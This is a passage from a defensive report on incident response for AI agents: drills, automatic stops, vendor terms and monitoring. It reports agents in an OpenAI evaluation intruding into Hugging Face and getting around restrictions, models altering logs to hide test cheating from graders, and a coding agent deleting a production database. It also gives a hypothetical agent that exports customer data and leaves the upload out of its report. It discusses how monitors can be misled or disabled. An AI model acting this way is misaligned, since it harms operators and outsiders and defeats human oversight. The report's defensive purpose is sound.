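- build mechanisms that can rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent
- write down the intended response to defined scenarios, with software to enforce it (the next section covers when to automate a response)

A gateway gives responders one place to cut traffic, and a single-use machine leaves an agent fewer places to hide a copy of its work. The agencies don't define "rapidly", so each operator has to set its own target.

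They also tell operators to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses, and to have people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them. Only people should run these attacks if an AI tester could damage a critical system by straying from its task.

### Vendors and other outside contacts

The wholesaler's harness vendor holds the agent's trajectory, its model provider controls the model, and its bank can block a payment. But the Coalition for Secure AI assigns incident detection to the customer, along with managing prompts, filtering and monitoring, while providers secure the model and the infrastructure that runs it. A customer may therefore have to diagnose a fault from evidence that another company holds.

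Participants in NIST's May workshop wanted stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendor duties, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The lawyers at the National Law Review advise checking the terms on notice, cooperation, confidentiality and indemnity. For an agent that moves money, these could become:

- an emergency contact who answers at any hour and can pause the agent
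- delivery of the trajectory within a fixed number of hours, in a format the customer can search
- a retention period longer than the customer usually takes to notice a fault
- prompt warning of incidents at the vendor and of changes to the model
- permission to share the evidence with affected parties and authorities, whose deadlines a later section covers

Banks have only limited regulatory backing when they ask for such terms. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) describes the OCC's language as largely permissive, with no new supervisory expectations. A small customer will usually have to accept a standard contract, but it can choose a vendor whose ordinary product lets customers export trajectories and pause agents themselves, which may be more useful during an incident than a right to sue.

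A supplier who receives the same payment forty times also needs somewhere to report it. They can use the inbound reporting channel in the second Key Practice, but it is of little use if nobody checks it over the weekend.

### Three frameworks and the evidence for them

Besides the responsibility table, the Coalition for Secure AI's framework covers CACAO, an open format for playbooks that software can read. Each step, such as revoking a key or checking whether payments have stopped, is a structured entry that a tool can run and log. Organisations can share these playbooks and test them like other software, though a step that names the wrong key will still fail.

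All six of the Coalition's sample playbooks deal with attacks, such as prompt injection and poisoned training data. The Coalition also lists "rogue agentic AI" as a type of incident, but its example is an assistant that closes a curtain when the user says thanks. Operators who want a playbook for payments an agent makes without instructions must write one themselves.

The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (Japan's AI Safety Institute, 2026) helps find weak spots by rating a system on observability (how well people can see what it is doing and why) and controllability (how precisely they can limit its effects). The wholesaler can stop its invoice agent in seconds but must ask a vendor for the trajectory. The Institute calls this combination "limited observation" and expects it to lead to excessive countermeasures. The company would gain more from quicker access to the trajectory than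 from a third way to stop the agent.

In-Q-Tel is a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies. Its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes a 60-minute role-play focused on decisions about a fictional AI system. In one scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detector while others are using it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. This scenario is good practice in deciding whether to keep relying on a doubtful system, but it does not test how quickly anyone can stop one.

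Brennen also wants every AI system to have a short-term containment plan before deployment, since finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. The wholesaler's plan is for clerks to pay urgent invoices by hand. Without such a plan, managers will press for a restart before anyone knows what went wrong.

In-Q-Tel's analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 found that 95 per cent involved no attacker. The data predate today's agents, and victims may be less willing to publicise attacks than malfunctions. Even so, an organisation that starts with the Coalition's playbooks should add one for malfunctions early on.

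There is little evidence that organisations use any of the three. Brennen says that In-Q-Tel is working with partners across the US government to promote good practice, but gives no figures. NIST listed the In-Q-Tel guidebook and the Japanese approach among existing resources at its workshop, but this does not show that organisations use them. The Japanese framework is conceptual, with implementation guides still to come, and the AI Safety Institute says that it is not a list of best practices. No organisation appears to have published a comparison of its response times before and after adopting any of the three.

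The general case for preparation is somewhat stronger, though it rests on practitioners' experience. Saul says the customers who respond fastest to AI incidents are better prepared but do not have more tools or larger teams. He gives no numbers, and his employer sells the cloud services involved, but his team sees many incidents.

### A 60-minute drill with two failing agents

Drills are part of the second Key Practice. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends discussion exercises every quarter and hands-on drills that measure response times. The drill below combines the two. It takes place on a Saturday morning and uses test copies of the wholesaler's agents, connected to a dummy bank and dummy orders. A facilitator keeps time and plays anyone who is absent.

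The invoice agent begins paying invoices twice and writes in the supplier notes that several accounts are closed. The purchasing agent reads the notes and starts cancelling orders. A third agent, which plans deliveries, also reads the notes but is working properly. The operations manager, who normally approves cutting off shared services, cannot be reached.

| Minute | Event | Time to measure | Pass | What a failure reveals |
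|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Alert about duplicate payments | Alert to the invoice agent's last payment | 6 minutes | A gap in the rota, missing login rights, or an analyst who thinks a pause needs approval |
| 5 | Alert about cancelled orders | Alert to the purchasing agent's last action | 6 minutes | Everyone is busy with the first alert |
| 5 | The same alert | Alert to someone naming the notes as a possible link | 10 minutes | The inventory omits shared channels, or nobody opened it |
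| 15 | Team needs the notes locked; operations manager does not answer | First call to the file being locked | 10 minutes | Old phone numbers, or a deputy who does not know that they are one |
| 25 | Team asks the harness vendor for the trajectory | Call to a named person agreeing to send it | 15 minutes | The contact is a sales line, or the contract is silent |
| 40 | Sales manager demands the purchasing agent back | None | Nobody restarts it | Staff give way to seniority |
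| 45 | Review begins | None | Every failure has an owner and a date for the repair | Nobody has time set aside for repairs |

The team passes if it meets every limit and the delivery agent is still planning routes at the end. If someone has stopped that agent, they did so wrongly, probably because of a shared credential or because a responder shut down everything on the list. If the vendor agrees beforehand, the team should call the vendor for real, because a call to a colleague playing the vendor doesn't test whether the vendor will answer.

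A team can stay within the first limit, pass the drill and still lose $30,000 to six minutes of duplicate payments. If the wholesaler finds that loss unacceptable, it needs a lower payment limit or a stop that software can trigger.

People also perform better when they know that a drill is coming, so one practice alert a year should arrive unannounced. O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)* describes how teams at Google re-create real production incidents, and the company can do the same for later scenarios. OpenAI's alert of 27 June would make a good scenario, because responding correctly depends on noticing that an alert can still be serious after someone has explained it.

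### A minimum version for small organisations

A firm with ten employees has no incident commander, no AI engineer and nobody on call at night, so it mostly can't staff all this. The AI Safety Institute cites a 2024 survey in which few small and medium-sized Japanese firms had prepared emergency procedures even for ordinary security incidents. A one-hour quarterly drill for six people would take 24 working hours a year, not counting time spent on repairs.

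Saul suggests starting with a single AI system. For a small firm, the following would probably take about a day to set up:

1. Write a one-page inventory entry for the agent that could do the most harm.
2. Choose two people who can each stop it from a phone and who don't take holidays at the same time.
3. Set up one stop that does not depend on the agent or its vendor, such as blocking its key at the bank, and time it twice a year.
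4. Print the emergency numbers for the vendor and the bank.
5. Run a 20-minute drill twice a year with one of the two people unavailable.

This leaves the nights uncovered. If an agent goes wrong at six on a Friday evening and nobody checks it until eight on Monday morning, it can do damage for 62 hours. The firm could pay an outside security company to watch it, but it is cheaper to let the agent make payments only during office hours and to have the bank enforce a daily limit. A $10,000 limit caps what the firm can lose in a day, even if nobody answers the phone.

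## Choosing which responses run automatically

Some agents can do their damage before anyone reads an alert. For these agents, an operator can set up a pre-authorised response, which is an action that a named person has approved in advance for software to take immediately under stated conditions. The food wholesaler's managers might let the harness pause the invoice agent whenever it tries to pay the same invoice twice, without waiting for the on-call analyst. Whether they should depends on how much harm the agent could do while the analyst decides and how much harm a mistaken pause would cause.

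### The time available

Responding to an incident takes time to detect the problem, decide what to do and act. Suppose the invoice agent starts paying duplicates at its maximum rate of one $5,000 payment a minute. The monitoring software takes a minute to raise an alert, the analyst takes ten minutes to answer it and decide, and pausing the agent takes 20 seconds. The agent keeps paying for 11 minutes and 20 seconds. If software makes the decision instead, the wholesaler avoids about ten of these payments, or $50,000. It still loses one or two because detection and the pause take just as long as before.

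Even an instant response can come too late if it starts after the harmful action. In 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. The same call to the company's cloud provider, Railway, also deleted the backups stored with the database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* draws on a post by the founder, Jeremy Crane. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to read an alert. Software that stopped the agent after the call went through would not have restored the data.

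Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that the agent found a long-lived access token on disk and used it to call an old interface meant for other programs. That interface deleted data immediately, with no way to undo it, while customers who deleted data through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to every deletion. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway also recovered the data, so PocketOS had a 30-hour outage but no permanent loss.

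People had far more time to respond to the Hugging Face intrusion. Investigators recovered 7,677 of the agents' actions from 11 July, the busiest day, so an hour's delay that day allowed about 320 more actions. By the next day the rate had halved to about 160 an hour, according to the daily counts in noze.

Most of these actions did no harm. Hugging Face said that most of the 17,600 it recovered had failed, according to Fortune (2026). A Hugging Face employee added that the agents had made every destructive call to the cloud provider as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. The time the agents took to gain something valuable is a better measure of how long responders had than the number of actions. The agents needed up to 13 hours to take control across several clusters, so a responder who spent an hour deciding would probably still have acted before they had spread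 that far.

PocketOS needed protection before the call went through. Railway could have refused the call, asked a person to confirm it or delayed its effect, and its repair added a delay. At Hugging Face the damage built up over many actions, so stopping the agents partway through would still have prevented a good deal of it. But a slow incident can include quick, irreversible steps. Once agents had read 956 of OpenAI's secrets on 19 July, that could not be undone. An operator should protect such secrets in advance, even if it expects to have hours to respond to everything else.

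### When to stop without asking

Where a stop would still help, the operator has to weigh the harm from waiting against the cost of a wrongful stop. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real. Let *H* be the harm that the operator avoids by stopping now instead of waiting for a person, and let *C* be the cost of a wrongful stop. There are four possible results:

| | The alert is real | The alert is false |
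|---|---|---|
| Software stops the agent now | No further harm | Loss of *C* |
| Software waits for a person | Loss of *H* | No loss |

Waiting costs *pH* on average, and stopping costs (1 − *p*)*C*. Stopping is cheaper when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

For the invoice agent, *H* is the $50,000 that the agent would pay out while the analyst was deciding, assuming none of the money comes back. A wrongful pause loses the wholesaler $400 a day in early-payment discounts, so if it lasts five working days while people look for a nonexistent fault, *C* is $2,000. The threshold is 2,000 / 52,000, or about 3.8 per cent, so the wholesaler should let software pause the agent even if 25 alerts are false for every real one.

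Now suppose an alert suggests that another agent is wrongly changing prices on the platform every customer uses to order. Waiting for a person would cost $200,000 in underpriced sales, but shutting down the platform would cost $1,000,000 in spoiled stock and lost orders. The threshold is 1,000,000 / 1,200,000, or about 83 per cent. Software should shut the platform down only if at least five alerts are real for every false one, and few monitoring rules are that accurate.

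The wholesaler also has options between a shutdown and waiting, which a team would miss if it asked only whether to automate the shutdown. Software could remove the agent's permission to change prices and leave the platform running at its current prices. If this costs $20,000 when the alert is false and avoids $150,000 of harm when it is real, the threshold for automating it falls to about 12 per cent. For an alert with a 30 per cent chance of being real, removing the permission gains $31,000 on average (0.3 × $150,000 − 0.7 × $20,000), while a shutdown loses $640,000.

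*H* covers only the harm done while a person is deciding, so it shrinks if the analyst answers faster and is close to zero if the damage was complete before the alert. For PocketOS, *H* would have been zero, however large the total loss. *C* depends on how long a wrongful stop lasts. If someone reviews the invoice agent's pause within a day, *C* falls from $2,000 to $400 and the threshold falls from 3.8 to 0.8 per cent. Quick review after an automatic stop therefore makes it reasonable to automate more responses.

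The calculation also underestimates the harm from waiting, because it assumes that the person eventually makes the right decision. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff investigated a real problem and advised that the run could continue. If people sometimes make this mistake, the harm from waiting includes everything that follows from it, which may be far more than ten minutes' worth.

### Where the rule can mislead

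Nobody knows *p* exactly. If a monitoring rule has raised 20 alerts and one was real, the best estimate is 5 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 25 per cent. The invoice agent's threshold falls within that range, so 20 alerts are too few to show whether *p* is above or below it. The wholesaler can still decide by considering which mistake would be easier to tolerate. Wrongful pauses would cost it at most $2,000 each, and it would notice them and could change the rule. The platform's threshold is 83 per cent, far above even the top of the range, so the uncertainty doesn't affect its decision. The next section covers how to measure the accuracy of alerts.

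Rare, extreme harms can dominate *H* without ever appearing in a company's records. Suppose that one real incident in a thousand ends with the agent breaking into another company, at a cost of $50 million. This adds $50,000 to the average harm, which doubles *H* for the invoice agent and lowers its threshold to about 2 per cent. A team that estimates *H* from last year's ten incidents will almost certainly leave out the $50 million loss. Wrongful stops can also cause rare, extreme harm. For example, pausing an agent that schedules medicine deliveries may be dangerous on one night even if it is harmless on most others.

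Outsiders may bear much of the harm, as Hugging Face did in July, while the operator bears nearly all of the cost of a stop. If the pricing agent on the wholesaler's platform were also sending customers' bank details to strangers, the customers might lose $4 million while the wholesaler waited. The wholesaler would set the threshold at 83 per cent if it counted only its own $200,000 loss, but at about 19 per cent if it counted everyone's losses. A company has a financial reason to prefer the higher figure, so someone who isn't responsible for its sales should check what *H* includes.

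The formula treats each alert separately, but errors can also occur together. A faulty update to a monitor could wrongly stop forty agents in the same minute. The wholesaler's clerks can pay one agent's invoices by hand but can't do the work of forty, so stopping all forty costs much more than forty times as much as stopping one.

A cap on automatic stops helps with this. For example, software could stop agents in up to three business functions within ten minutes, then call a person before stopping any more. The cap should count functions rather than individual agents, because a single run can involve hundreds of agents. In the OpenAI incident, all 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to the same evaluation, so stopping that evaluation would have used only one of the three stops.

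### Which responses suit automation

The threshold for running a response automatically depends on the response as much as on the alert. The most important properties are whether people can undo the response, how many other systems it affects, and how much harm could result from waiting for a person.

| Response | Reversibility | Reach | Cost of delay | Who should trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
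| Throttle: limit how fast the agent can act | Full, within seconds | One agent | High if the agent repeats a harmful action quickly | Software |
| Remove a tool | Full, though a job may fail halfway | One ability of one agent | High if the tool can pay, delete or send | Software |
| Pause the agent | Good if the harness saves its place | The agent and whatever depends on it | High while it is doing harm | Software, if people can cover the work |
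| Revoke a credential | Partial: somebody must issue a new one | Everything that uses the credential | High if someone may have copied it | Software if only the agent uses it; otherwise a person |
| Isolate a host (cut a machine off from the network) | Fairly good, but interrupted work may be lost | Every program on the machine | High if the agent is spreading | Software on test machines; a person on shared ones |
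| Shut down a service | The service returns, the lost business may not | All users, including customers | Varies widely | A person |
| Delete data | None without a separate copy | Everyone who needs the data, including investigators | Usually low, since blocking access protects it | Never automatic |
| Act on another organisation's system | Often unknown to the operator | Outsiders who agreed to nothing | Sometimes high | Never automatic |

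Throttling deserves wider use. If software cuts the invoice agent from one payment a minute to one an hour, the agent can make at most one payment in the ten minutes the analyst needs, and a false alarm does very little harm because urgent invoices still go through. Throttling does not help when a single call can do the damage, as at PocketOS. In such cases, the useful automatic response is to remove or block the tool before the agent calls it.

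Whether software should revoke a credential automatically depends on what else uses it, which the inventory shows. Only the invoice agent uses the wholesaler's bank key, so software can ask the bank to revoke it. If payroll used the same key, revoking it automatically on the last Friday of the month would leave the staff unpaid. The agent may also have other keys that still work, a problem covered in the section on containment.

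Data should never be deleted automatically, because other responses can achieve nearly the same effect. If an agent has saved stolen passwords or made a copy of itself, software can block access to those files and stop them from running, and a person can delete them after the investigators have finished. In July OpenAI's responders disabled the 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages, so the repositories could still be deleted after the investigation.

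Software should not act automatically on someone else's system, though this is harder to rule out because urgent harm may be happening there. If software logged in to the victim's server with the credentials the agent had stolen and removed whatever the agent had left behind, it might interfere with the victim's own response, and the operator could be committing a second intrusion. The operator also doesn't know what else runs on that server. Software can instead send the victim an urgent warning and cut the agent's connection from the operator's side. When OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials on 20 July, it rightly asked Hugging Face to revoke them. The operator's own accounts with a bank or cloud provider are different, because the operator has the right to block them.

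Approval should be specific enough that a programmer could implement it and an auditor could check it. For the invoice agent, the written entry might be:

- **Trigger:** a second payment against the same invoice, or any attempt to change a supplier's bank details.
- **Action:** the harness refuses the payment or change, pauses the agent and calls the on-call analyst.
- **Limit:** this agent only. Software may not touch the accounting system.
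- **If nobody answers:** the agent stays paused and clerks pay urgent invoices.
- **Approval:** head of accounts payable, for six months, or until the model or its tools change.

The expiry date matters because *p*, *H* and *C* all change. If the wholesaler raises the payment limit to $20,000, *H* quadruples, and an approval from last spring is based on an outdated value.

### How much to automate

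Organisations with similar agents could reasonably make very different choices. The best argument for automating a lot is that people can be the slowest or least reliable part of a response, as they were at OpenAI on 27 June and 19 July. In a test environment, a wrongful stop wastes machine time and delays a result, but no customer is relying on the run. *C* is therefore small, while *H* may include a break-in at another company. Having a person spend half an hour on the decision adds little besides delay.

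The US agencies favour automation in that setting. Their sixth Key Practice includes automatically shutting down affected trajectories and pausing similar agents, according to the National Law Review. Pausing the similar agents rather than shutting them down fits the threshold rule, because they are less likely to be doing harm and a pause is less disruptive. The agencies also want shutdown policies to cover control failures and cases where a monitor stops working or someone tampers with it, The Vanguard USA reports.

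OpenAI also aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). For now, an AI monitor reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff, who then follow the company's 30-minute rule for pausing. This makes stopping the default, so an unsure responder cannot simply let the run continue. Thirty minutes would allow about 160 more actions at the rate of Hugging Face's busiest day, and is 200 times as long as the PocketOS deletion took. The arrangement suits intrusions that build up over hours, but an operator that adopts it still needs other protection against single destructive calls.

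The case for automating fewer responses is strongest for agents that customers already depend on. Most security alerts are false, and each time one of these agents is stopped by mistake, somebody's work is interrupted. After a few such interruptions, managers will ask for exemptions, and the exempted agents may be the ones with the most access. Automation also requires software that can stop many agents at once. A bug in that software, or an attacker with its password, could halt more of the company's work than any of the agents could.

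An automatic stop can't be more accurate than the alert that triggers it. Anthropic has concentrated more on testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage than on automatic shutdowns, according to Axios. That order is sensible for responses that would do real damage if a poor monitor triggered them, but it is a weaker reason to delay responses that disrupt little. An operator doesn't need a well-tested monitor to throttle an agent for ten minutes, and agents keep running while the monitors are tested.

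The disagreement is therefore largely about *C*. A laboratory can automate the stopping of test runs now, because it can restart them. A company with agents in daily use should begin by automating throttles, blocked calls, and pauses where staff can take over the work, and let people decide whether to stop whole services. For responses in between, it can first run the rule for a month in a mode that only records what it would have stopped. The company could then find out, for example, that the rule would have stopped payroll for no reason, without anyone missing a pay day. A later part of this report covers how people should make the remaining decisions within minutes and with incomplete information.

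### Stops that an attacker provokes

If software stops an agent under known conditions, an outsider may be able to create those conditions. Suppose the wholesaler's harness pauses the invoice agent whenever an incoming email appears to contain hidden instructions. A competitor could halt the company's buying by sending one such email every morning, without breaking into anything. The agent would never obey the emails, but the pauses would leave suppliers unpaid, and the purchasing agent would stop ordering from them.

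The attacker may also want the rule switched off. Suppose the rule raises 20 alerts in a normal month and two are real, so *p* is 10 per cent, above the threshold of 3.8 per cent. If the attacker adds 80 false alerts, two in 100 are real and *p* falls to 2 per cent. By its own calculation, the company should then stop pausing the agent automatically, and once it does, the attacker can begin the real attack. A team that sees a sudden rise in false alarms should find out who is causing them before it relaxes the rule.

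A fraudster might exploit a pause in the invoice agent's work. The agent is not allowed to change a supplier's bank details, but a hurried clerk paying urgent invoices by hand might accept new details from a convincing email. The manual fallback needs the same limits as the agent, or stopping the agent will make fraud easier.

These examples rest on incentives and not on recorded attacks, so it is hard to judge how often they will occur. The defences are cheap enough to adopt anyway:

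- **Choose triggers that outsiders can't easily cause.** An agent's attempt to make a forbidden payment is a better reason to pause it than a suspicious email in its inbox.
- **Aim the response at the source.** If one sender's email looks hostile, software can set aside that email and let the agent process the rest.
- **Limit repetition.** After a second stop from the same cause in a day, a person should review the rule before it fires again, with the agent throttled and its riskiest tools removed in the meantime.

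The agencies' advice about monitor failures involves a trade-off. If an agent under test can disable its monitor, the laboratory has good reason to stop the agent as soon as the monitor stops reporting. But if a deployer follows the same policy, anyone who can crash the monitor can stop all of the deployer's agents. The deployer could keep a second, simpler monitor on another system and, if the main one fails, remove agents' access to tools that can make payments or delete data. Agents that only read and summarise could then keep running.

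### Automatic responses that set each other off

Stops can spread from one agent to another without an attacker. The wholesaler's harness might pause the invoice agent over one odd payment. The purchasing agent then stops ordering from the unpaid suppliers, as designed. A monitor flags the delivery agent as abnormal because it suddenly has nothing to plan, and pauses it too. By Monday the shops have no vegetables, although the purchasing and delivery agents were working properly and the invoice agent may have been too.

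Responses can also undo each other. Many companies run software that replaces a crashed program within seconds. If that software treats a paused agent as crashed, it will start an unpaused copy. The stopping software then pauses the copy, another copy starts, and the agent gets a few seconds of work done each time.

Financial markets have more experience than most industries with automatically pausing interacting programs. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC. A large investor had set a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis (contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever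 the price.

High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and began passing them among themselves. Their trading raised the volume, and the selling program responded by selling faster. Later in the price drop, the firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings. Together, the programs drove the price down by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, although none of them had malfunctioned.

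At 14:45:28 New York time, the exchange's software automatically paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. CME Group, which runs the exchange, told investigators that the price rose more than 40 points, or about 4 per cent, in the next three minutes. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause (CME Group, 2010), so buyers had a chance to come in before the selling continued.

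This is good evidence that a very short pause can interrupt a loop between programs, but it is only one event, and the price might have turned without the pause. CME Group also had an interest in praising its own safeguard, though the regulators' staff reached a similar view. The pause left the original cause in place. The selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the other 40,000 or so by about 14:51, as the market rose. An AI agent that resumes unchanged after a pause likewise has the same task and the same fault.

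Automatic pauses made matters worse in individual shares on the same afternoon. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that people could check what was happening. Many of these pauses began at about the same time, and a significant number of firms then withdrew from the market, leaving some sellers with no real buyers. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share and others at $100,000. Each firm's pause was a reasonable precaution, but CFTC and SEC staff concluded that many firms withdrawing at once can leave a market without buyers, even though a single withdrawal may matter little.

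Later events support this, though not conclusively. On 24 August 2015, prices of exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, fell steeply while safeguards kept nearly half of the shares they held from opening on time in New York. About a fifth of the funds lost 20 per cent or more, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Regulators had added automatic pauses for single securities after 2010, and these also interrupted trading in many of the funds, the SEC's chair said in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* (2015). Some funds traded far below the value of their holdings, perhaps because traders could not buy and sell the funds and the holdings together. In March 2020, by contrast, 15-minute halts covered the whole US share market. The MWCB Working Group reviewed these halts and concluded that they appeared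 to calm the market without causing harm.

Pausing linked parts together seems to have worked better than pausing only some of them, so the wholesaler can decide beforehand which agents should pause as a group. It can also alert the monitors of dependent agents when a stop is under way, so that they don't treat its effects as a new fault. It should test the stops together, because testing each one alone would not reveal the chain of events that left the shops without vegetables.

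The comparison with markets has serious limits, however. Every E-Mini order passed through one exchange, which could hold them all for five seconds. An AI agent may work through a bank, a cloud provider and a dozen other services that no single operator can pause. The exchange could also use price as a simple trigger, whereas a monitor has to judge whether an agent's behaviour is harmful. Traders could profit by stepping in to buy, but nobody corrects a paused agent unless an operator has arranged it.

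Exchanges could also cancel the most absurd trades after the market closed. An operator can sometimes undo damage too, as Railway did when it recovered PocketOS's data, but it can't undo the theft of a password. The trading programs also weren't trying to get around the pause, whereas agents under test at OpenAI got around several restrictions. An operator should therefore assume that some agents will keep working through any route its pause leaves open.

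## Detecting agent incidents and judging their severity

Automatic stops and human decisions both start with an alert, so an operator has to choose what to monitor. Five kinds of record are useful: the agent's trajectory, the harness's records, activity on the host (the machine the agent runs on), network traffic, and the identity and audit logs of the systems the agent acts on.

### One database export in five kinds of record

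Suppose the food wholesaler has a reporting agent that writes scripts on a company server to produce weekly sales charts. It normally reads about 500 rows of sales totals from the order database. One night the charting software fails. The agent copies a table of 80,000 customers, compresses it into a 40-megabyte file and uploads it to a free charting website. Nobody told it to use customer records or outside websites. It then finishes the chart and reports that the job is done.

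| Source | What appears | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | The failed chart, the query for all customers, the upload command and perhaps the agent's reasons | Anything the agent's scripts did without reporting back |
| Harness | A database call outside the agent's task and a script that it allowed to run | What the script did after it started |
| Host | A compression program starts, a 40 MB file appears and an upload program runs | Whether the task called for any of this |
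| Network | 40 MB goes to a website that the agent has never contacted | The contents, if the connection is encrypted |
| Identity and audit logs | The reporting agent's account reads 80,000 customer rows at 02:10 | The reason, and which agent did it if several share the account |

Most of these records have an innocent explanation. A manager might have asked for a full customer list, and the upload might be a backup. But if the same agent reads 80,000 customer rows and uploads 40 MB to a new website two minutes later, an analyst should investigate at once.

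Elastic, a security company that sells detection software, recommends watching for outcomes such as collected credentials and unusual destinations, even when an approved agent is responsible. A rule that exempts everything the reporting agent does would miss this export. Elastic based its advice on public accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion.

The wholesaler should send all five kinds of record to the monitoring system its analysts already use. SC Media warns that a separate system for agents becomes "a second console nobody watches". Combining the records is hard because the harness, database and website connection may belong to three different companies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists logging across distributed infrastructure among the unsolved problems. This review for NIST drew on 87 papers and three workshops, and found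 that best practices and tested methods were still at an early stage. NIST may update its log-management guide, SP 800-92, to cover AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### Key Practices 3 and 4

The third Key Practice from NIST, NSA and CISA is to monitor for unexpected activity. The National Law Review reports that operators should define each agent's security boundary and permitted actions, then monitor the model, harness, host and network, including the agent's trajectory, reasoning and outputs. Some of this monitoring should happen in real time.

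The agencies also suggest canaries, which are decoys placed where no agent has any reason to go. The wholesaler could create a fake customer table and raise an alert whenever anything reads it. Canaries cause few false alarms because legitimate work rarely touches them, though a backup program might. They will not detect an agent that takes only the real table.

The fourth practice is to test and protect the monitors. Operators should deny agents access to monitoring processes and logs, and have people and AI systems attack the monitors to find weaknesses. They should also assume that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor reading it, since many monitors are language models that text in a trajectory could mislead. A monitor should therefore have few permissions beyond raising an alert or triggering an approved response.

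TechRadar's objection that the four layers omit identity matters most when a vendor hosts the agent. The vendor then holds the trajectory, the harness records and probably the host records, but the customer still has the logs of its own database, cloud accounts and login system. The article advises customers to learn each agent's normal behaviour from those logs and raise an alert when it changes. For the reporting agent, a simple rule would flag any night when it reads more than 5,000 rows or opens a table it has never used.

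The July incident supports the objection. Unusual identity-related activity triggered the 19 July alert that led OpenAI to discover its agents' part in the intrusion. OpenAI's new monitoring baseline for its research systems covers identity and access as well as networks, and the company is adding sensors on host machines. An experienced security team would probably collect identity logs whether or not the agencies listed them, but a team that treats the four layers as a complete checklist could miss its most useful evidence.

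Network monitoring can also work well by itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, noticed unusual data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The institute contained the incident within an hour, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*.

### Why the agent's own account is not proof

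The reporting agent's final message was true but left out the upload. An agent can omit something because it judged the detail unimportant, lost track of it during a long task, or was trying to hide it. Analysts can't tell which from the message, so they should check it against records the agent did not write.

OpenAI found that models involved in the July incident sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from the test's automatic grader. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read, and it found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers. These findings are only partly reassuring, because a successful attempt would have been harder to observe.

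It is safest for the receiving system to write the record and immediately copy it to storage where the agent cannot use its credentials to change or delete it. In the wholesaler's case, the database would log the 80,000-row read and copy the entry to an account that only the security team can open. The team should also get an alert if entries stop arriving, since an empty log can mean either that there was no activity or that the connection broke.

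An agent's reasoning is useful for detecting problems but unreliable for ruling them out. If the reporting agent writes that it is about to use an outside website against the rules, a monitor should raise an alert. Even if the agent also writes that the manager would surely approve, the alert should stay open until someone asks the manager.

### Why most alerts are false

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alerts when harmful actions are rare. Suppose an organisation's agents take one million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor catches 95 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. A second, independent check reviews every alert and passes on 90 per cent of the true ones and 1 per cent of the false ones.

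| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions in a day | 10 | 999,990 | – |
| Flagged by the monitor | 9.5 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after the second check | 8.55 | About 10 | 46% |

The last column is the monitor's precision. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, the first monitor would create about 168 hours of work a day, enough for 21 analysts on eight-hour shifts. The second check reduces this to about three hours, but raises the number of harmful actions missed each day from 0.5 to 1.45 because it sometimes dismisses a true alert.

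Reducing false alarms improves precision much more than catching the last few harmful actions does. A perfect catch rate would add only half a true alert a day, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise the first monitor's precision from 0.9 to 1.9 per cent. Under the threshold rule in the previous section, the wholesaler should pause its invoice agent automatically only if more than 3.8 per cent of alerts are real. The first monitor alone would not meet that standard, but the two checks together would.

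Precision also depends on how common harmful actions are where the monitor runs. If 10,000 of the million actions were harmful, as might happen in a test of hacking ability, about 91 per cent of the first monitor's alerts would be true. A laboratory running such a test can therefore act on alerts from software that would overwhelm an ordinary company with false alarms.

Simple statistical rules have the same problem. SC Media suggests flagging an agent when its output exceeds the historical average by three standard deviations (a measure of how much output usually varies). If the amounts follow a bell curve, this flags about 1,300 in every million normal outputs. Real workloads often have more extreme days, such as the end of a financial year, than a bell curve predicts, so the true number could be much higher.

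### Why two checks are rarely independent

The 46 per cent figure assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. In practice, they often use the same records or similar models, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 false alerts come from a nightly backup that both checks mistake for data theft. The second check then flags all 200, plus 1 per cent of the other 800, for a total of 208 false alerts a day. Precision falls from 46 to about 4 per cent. The wholesaler could add a rule for this backup, but the two checks would still share other mistakes.

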